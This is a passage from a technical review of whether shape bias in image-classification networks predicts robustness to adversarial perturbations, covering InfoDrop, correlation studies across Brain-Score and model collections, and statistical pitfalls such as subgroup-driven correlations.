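Lu and colleagues report that their networks also resist adversarial attacks better than conventionally trained ones. Greater use of shape may explain this, but so may the contrast stage of training, which removes weak frequency components from the images. That stage alone accounts for most of the rise in shape bias. Networks trained with only the contrast stage had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for only the blur stage and 85% for all three stages. A network trained on images without weak components may become less sensitive to faint changes in general, including those made by an attacker.

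The team already has a suitable control. They trained a network on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour, but in random order instead of in order of age, and it ended with a lower shape bias. If the network trained in order of age were also harder to attack than the control, differences in the training images could not easily explain the result.

A higher shape bias score does not guarantee robustness, even without an attack. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained on images altered in different ways. Networks with higher shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. The paper advises against trying to improve robustness by raising shape bias.

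### Gains at the same budget

*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a clean comparison. Its method, InfoDrop, switches off some of a network's responses during training, mostly in parts of the image that look like their surroundings. The network then has to rely more on edges, corners and other distinctive places.

For each small patch p in an early layer, the method measures how closely the patch matches the patches p′ around it, and makes the chance r of switching off its response proportional to

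$$r(p) \propto \left(\sum_{p'} e^{-\|p-p'\|^2/2h^2}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here h sets how similar two patches must be to count as a match, and T controls how strongly the method favours switching off responses to repetitive areas. The sum covers 49 patches, including p itself, so it is 49 in a plain wall, where all the patches are alike, and about 1 at a corner that matches nothing around it. With T = 1, the response to the wall is therefore about 49 times as likely to be switched off as the response to the corner.

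After this training, the researchers removed InfoDrop and trained the network a little further on ordinary images, so the final network has no random component that could mask its gradients. To measure shape use, they cut images into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces. A standard network scored 93.0% on the shuffled images and the InfoDrop network scored 79.9%, which suggests that the InfoDrop network depends more on how the image is arranged. But shuffling also breaks up object parts and scenes, so a cue-conflict score would have been useful too.

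The team attacked four CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD at three l∞ budgets.

| Training | Unaltered, % correct | 1/255, % correct | 2/255, % correct | 8/255, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.57 | 55.26 | 7.99 | 0.01 |
| InfoDrop | 94.08 | 59.35 | 12.41 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial | 86.62 | 82.03 | 77.44 | 42.05 |
| Adversarial and InfoDrop | 86.50 | 82.06 | 77.41 | 43.19 |

The standard and InfoDrop networks are almost equally accurate on unaltered images, and neither was trained on adversarial examples. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, InfoDrop adds 4.1 points of robust accuracy over the standard network, and adversarial training adds 26.8. At 2/255, InfoDrop adds 4.4 points and adversarial training adds 69.5. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, InfoDrop adds 0.02 points and adversarial training adds 42.0.

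Even InfoDrop's small gain may come from making the network somewhat less sensitive to random changes, rather than from shape. On Caltech-256, InfoDrop raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 66.4% to 69.6%, and in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, training on noisy images also improved resistance to small attacks. Combining InfoDrop with adversarial training adds 1.1 points at 8/255 and nothing at the smaller budgets, and a 1.1-point difference could easily arise between two training runs.

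Sun and colleagues' edge-based networks are the only ones here with reported gains close to those of adversarial training at a standard budget. On ImageNet at 4/255, they gain 22.7 points over a standard network, compared with 30.2 for adversarial training. The 22.7-point gain is an upper limit, because the attack was still succeeding more often with every added step. The gain also depends on a detector that ignores faint edges.

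## Correlations between shape measures and robustness across models

Training experiments compare a few networks that differ in one respect. Researchers can also check whether, among many trained networks, those with higher shape scores are harder to attack. Subramanian and colleagues made a similar comparison using the frequency channels of 76 networks. Such comparisons cover far more architectures and training methods than any single experiment, so they can show whether a pattern found in ResNet-50 holds more widely. But the networks differ in many ways at once, and any of those differences may explain a correlation between two scores.

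### 144 networks and 105 benchmarks

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran one of the broadest comparisons. They used Brain-Score, a public library that scores how closely networks match human and animal vision, and tested 144 of its networks on 105 benchmarks of three kinds:

- Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex.
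- Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers and errors with people's.
- Engineering benchmarks measure its performance on tasks such as labelling ordinary, distorted or cue-conflict images.

They attacked every network with AutoAttack at l∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. For each kind of benchmark, they averaged each network's scores and fitted a straight line to predict robust accuracy from that average. The table shows the percentage of variance in robust accuracy that each line explains.

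| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

Average similarity to human behaviour explains at most about 6% of the variance (a correlation of 0.24), and almost none of it at the two larger budgets.

The engineering average correlates best with robust accuracy at the smallest budget, but this may have little to do with human-like vision. As the budget shrinks towards zero, robust accuracy approaches ordinary accuracy, which is itself one of the engineering benchmarks. Networks that label photographs well will therefore tend to score well on both measures.

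The percentages also depend on which networks are in the collection. In an earlier version of the study with 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues found that the engineering average explained up to 27% of the variance and the neural average up to 13%.

### Shape, texture and broken silhouettes

Hoak and colleagues also correlated each benchmark with robust accuracy separately, because an average over dozens of benchmarks could hide a few that predict robustness well. They show the results as colours on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4, without giving the individual values. They call some benchmarks strong predictors, but even a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. With 105 benchmarks, about five would pass the usual 5% significance test at each budget by chance alone.

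Among the engineering benchmarks, the three that count shape answers on cue-conflict images kept the strongest positive correlations at 1/255, while most others weakened. These three, the shape bias score and two versions of shape accuracy, measure nearly the same thing, so they amount to one piece of evidence. Hoak and colleagues conclude that networks able to classify by shape "will be more robust", but a correlation cannot support that causal claim.

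Among the neural benchmarks, the strongest positive correlation at 1/255 was with recordings from V2, the second visual area of the cortex, as the animals viewed natural-looking textures. The researchers take this to mean that robust networks process texture more as people do. This is compatible with the shape result because a network can represent textures much as the brain does and still label objects by shape. The earlier version of the paper confuses these properties when it describes the cue-conflict scores as measures of a preference for texture.

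Some behavioural benchmarks break up an object's global structure by using silhouettes with the parts separated or wrongly put together. People lose more accuracy on these images than networks do, so a network scores as human-like if it also does badly on them. These scores correlated strongly and positively with robust accuracy at the smallest budget. Hoak and colleagues infer that being able to recognise objects without their global structure makes a network less robust.

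This fits the finding that adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy on shuffled images. However, at the two larger budgets the behavioural benchmarks were often negatively correlated with robust accuracy, so the result may not extend to stronger attacks. A network can also do badly on broken silhouettes because it recognises silhouettes poorly in general.

### How a few networks can create a correlation

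The study computes each correlation over all 144 networks, some of which were adversarially trained. Adversarial training raises both robustness and the cue-conflict score, so a few of these networks can produce a correlation even if robustness and the score are unrelated among the rest.

Suppose a collection has 16 standard networks and four adversarially trained ones, with these scores:

| Networks | Shape bias score, % | Accuracy under attack, % |
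|---|---|---|
| 4 standard | 20 | 10 |
| 4 standard | 20 | 30 |
| 4 standard | 40 | 10 |
| 4 standard | 40 | 30 |
| 1 adversarially trained | 50 | 50 |
| 1 adversarially trained | 50 | 70 |
| 1 adversarially trained | 70 | 50 |
| 1 adversarially trained | 70 | 70 |

Among the standard networks, those with a shape bias score of 40% are exactly as robust on average as those with 20%, so the correlation is zero. It is also zero among the adversarially trained networks. For all 20 together, the covariance of shape bias s and accuracy under attack a is

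$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,a) = C_{\text{within}} + p(1-p)\,\Delta_s\,\Delta_a$$

Here C_within is the average covariance within the groups, p is the share of adversarially trained networks, and Δ_s and Δ_a are the differences between the group averages. The adversarially trained networks average 60% on both measures, and the standard networks average 30% and 20%. The covariance is therefore 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 × 40 = 192. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations, 15.6 and 18.9, gives a correlation of 0.65.

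Across the 20 networks, shape bias appears to explain 42% of the variance in robustness, but it does not help predict a network's robustness once the training method is known. The correlation disappears when four of the networks are removed.

### Forty-eight copies of ResNet-50

Gavrikov and Keuper checked for this problem by analysing adversarially trained networks separately from the others. All 48 of their networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without outside data, so differences in architecture cannot create a correlation either. As before, they measured robustness with PGD at an l∞ budget of 0.5/255.

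Across all 48 networks, shape bias and accuracy under attack had a rank correlation of 0.47. The correlation was not statistically significant within either the 15 networks of the adversarial training series (including the control with a budget of zero) or the other 33.

The group averages resemble those in the invented example. In Gavrikov and Keuper's published scores, the 14 networks trained with a budget above zero average 45% on shape bias and 56% on accuracy under attack. The other 33 average about 27% on both. The most shape-biased network, trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, has a shape bias score of 81% but the lowest accuracy under attack, 12.3%.

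The within-group results are less clear than the reported zeros suggest. Gavrikov and Keuper report every non-significant correlation as 0, but in small groups a sizeable correlation can fail to reach significance. To be significant, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 in a group of 15 networks and about 0.34 in a group of 33. The published scores for the adversarial training series give a rank correlation of 0.44, almost as high as the one for the whole collection. The relation is an inverted U, which keeps the rank correlation from being higher.

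Among the other 33 networks, the published scores for shape bias and accuracy under attack have a correlation of only about 0.1. Ten networks trained with modern recipes, which combine longer training, stronger data augmentation and better optimisers, lower this figure considerably. They have low shape bias (about 20% or less) but fairly high accuracy under attack (23% to 40%). The correlation among the remaining 23 networks is about 0.6.

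The correlation of 0.6 is not good evidence that shape bias and robustness go together, because it comes from dropping networks after seeing their scores. It does show that finding no correlation depends on the choice of networks just as much as finding one would. Even if the correlation were real, it could have other causes. For example, the network trained on noisy images has both high shape bias and high accuracy under attack, and the noise could have raised both scores.

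Gavrikov and Keuper warn that their collection can neither prove nor rule out a causal link. Their 15 adversarially trained networks are also very similar to one another, so they provide less information than 15 independently designed ones would.

### Matched groups in a larger collection

There is an independent reason to doubt the robustness of the networks trained with modern recipes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured shape bias and robustness in 326 networks. Their main robustness score combines FGSM and ten-step PGD at an l∞ budget of 8/255, and a second score uses AutoAttack. Both scores are the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack.

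Across the whole collection, networks with higher shape bias scores were significantly more robust, and the paper states that increasing shape bias improves robustness. But it also compares networks trained in a particular way with similar standard ones. Each table cell gives the average for the standard networks first.

| What changed | Pairs | Shape bias score, % | Survive FGSM and PGD, % | Survive AutoAttack, % |
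|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 29 → 72 | 12 → 52 | 4 → 68 |
| Training on images with text | 24 | 35 → 56 | 18 → 10 | 9 → 1 |
| Pre-training without labels, then a new final layer | 13 | 34 → 40 | 20 → 10 | 8 → 6 |
| Larger training set (transformers) | 16 | 39 → 42 | 21 → 17 | 9 → 5 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 13 | 24 → 29 | 13 → 20 | 4 → 4 |
| A modern recipe, 600 passes | 19 | 25 → 27 | 12 → 47 | 3 → 5 |

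The recipe in the last row, from Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, seems to make networks almost as robust as adversarial training does, but AutoAttack removes nearly all of the gain. The AutoAttack budget was probably smaller than 8/255, because adversarially trained networks withstand it more often than they withstand the weaker attacks. A smaller budget would make the recipe's failure more striking. Gavrikov and Keuper used a much smaller budget still, so their ten networks may be more robust at that budget than this comparison suggests, but only a stronger attack could show whether they are.

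Of these six changes, only adversarial training clearly raises both shape bias and robustness to AutoAttack. Networks trained on images paired with text have 21 points more shape bias than the standard networks but are easier to attack. This is a counterexample to the idea that more shape-biased networks are generally harder to attack, and most experiments on shape and robustness leave out this kind of training. The comparison doesn't show that shape bias is harmful, because these networks also differ from the standard ones in several other ways, including their training data and how they choose a label.

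Large collections of models add most to training experiments by helping to check null results. A single experiment might find no gain in robustness because of some detail of its method. That explanation becomes less likely if shape bias rises under several unrelated kinds of training and robustness does not.

Subgroups in the same collection can show opposite trends. Hesse and colleagues found that robustness to attack correlated with lower robustness to common corruptions among convolutional networks, but with higher robustness to them among transformers. A correlation across all 326 networks therefore may not hold for a particular kind of network.

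### Missing networks and small budgets

Leaving networks out of a collection can also make its results misleading. Brain-Score lists scores for 434 networks, but Hoak and colleagues could obtain only 240. They removed 89 that were incompatible with ImageNet or could not be tested because of gradient masking. They then removed all seven VOne networks, whose first stage imitates cells in V1, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly.

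Leaving out these seven networks was reasonable, but they were built to resemble the brain, and their designers had reported that this made them harder to attack. Hoak and colleagues suggest that the reported robustness may have been overestimated, but a failed test doesn't show that. If the networks really are robust, removing them weakens the correlation with neural similarity. If they are not, including them with their reported robustness would have falsely strengthened it. Athalye and colleagues' methods for attacking through masked gradients might show whether the networks are robust.

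Another difficulty is that both studies used small perturbation budgets. The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255, but Hoak and colleagues tested only up to 1/255, and Gavrikov and Keuper up to 0.5/255. A network that resists a change of 0.5/255 may have no resistance at 4/255. At the usual limit, however, networks without adversarial training would have almost no accuracy left to compare, so a correlation across the whole collection would mostly reflect which networks had been adversarially trained.
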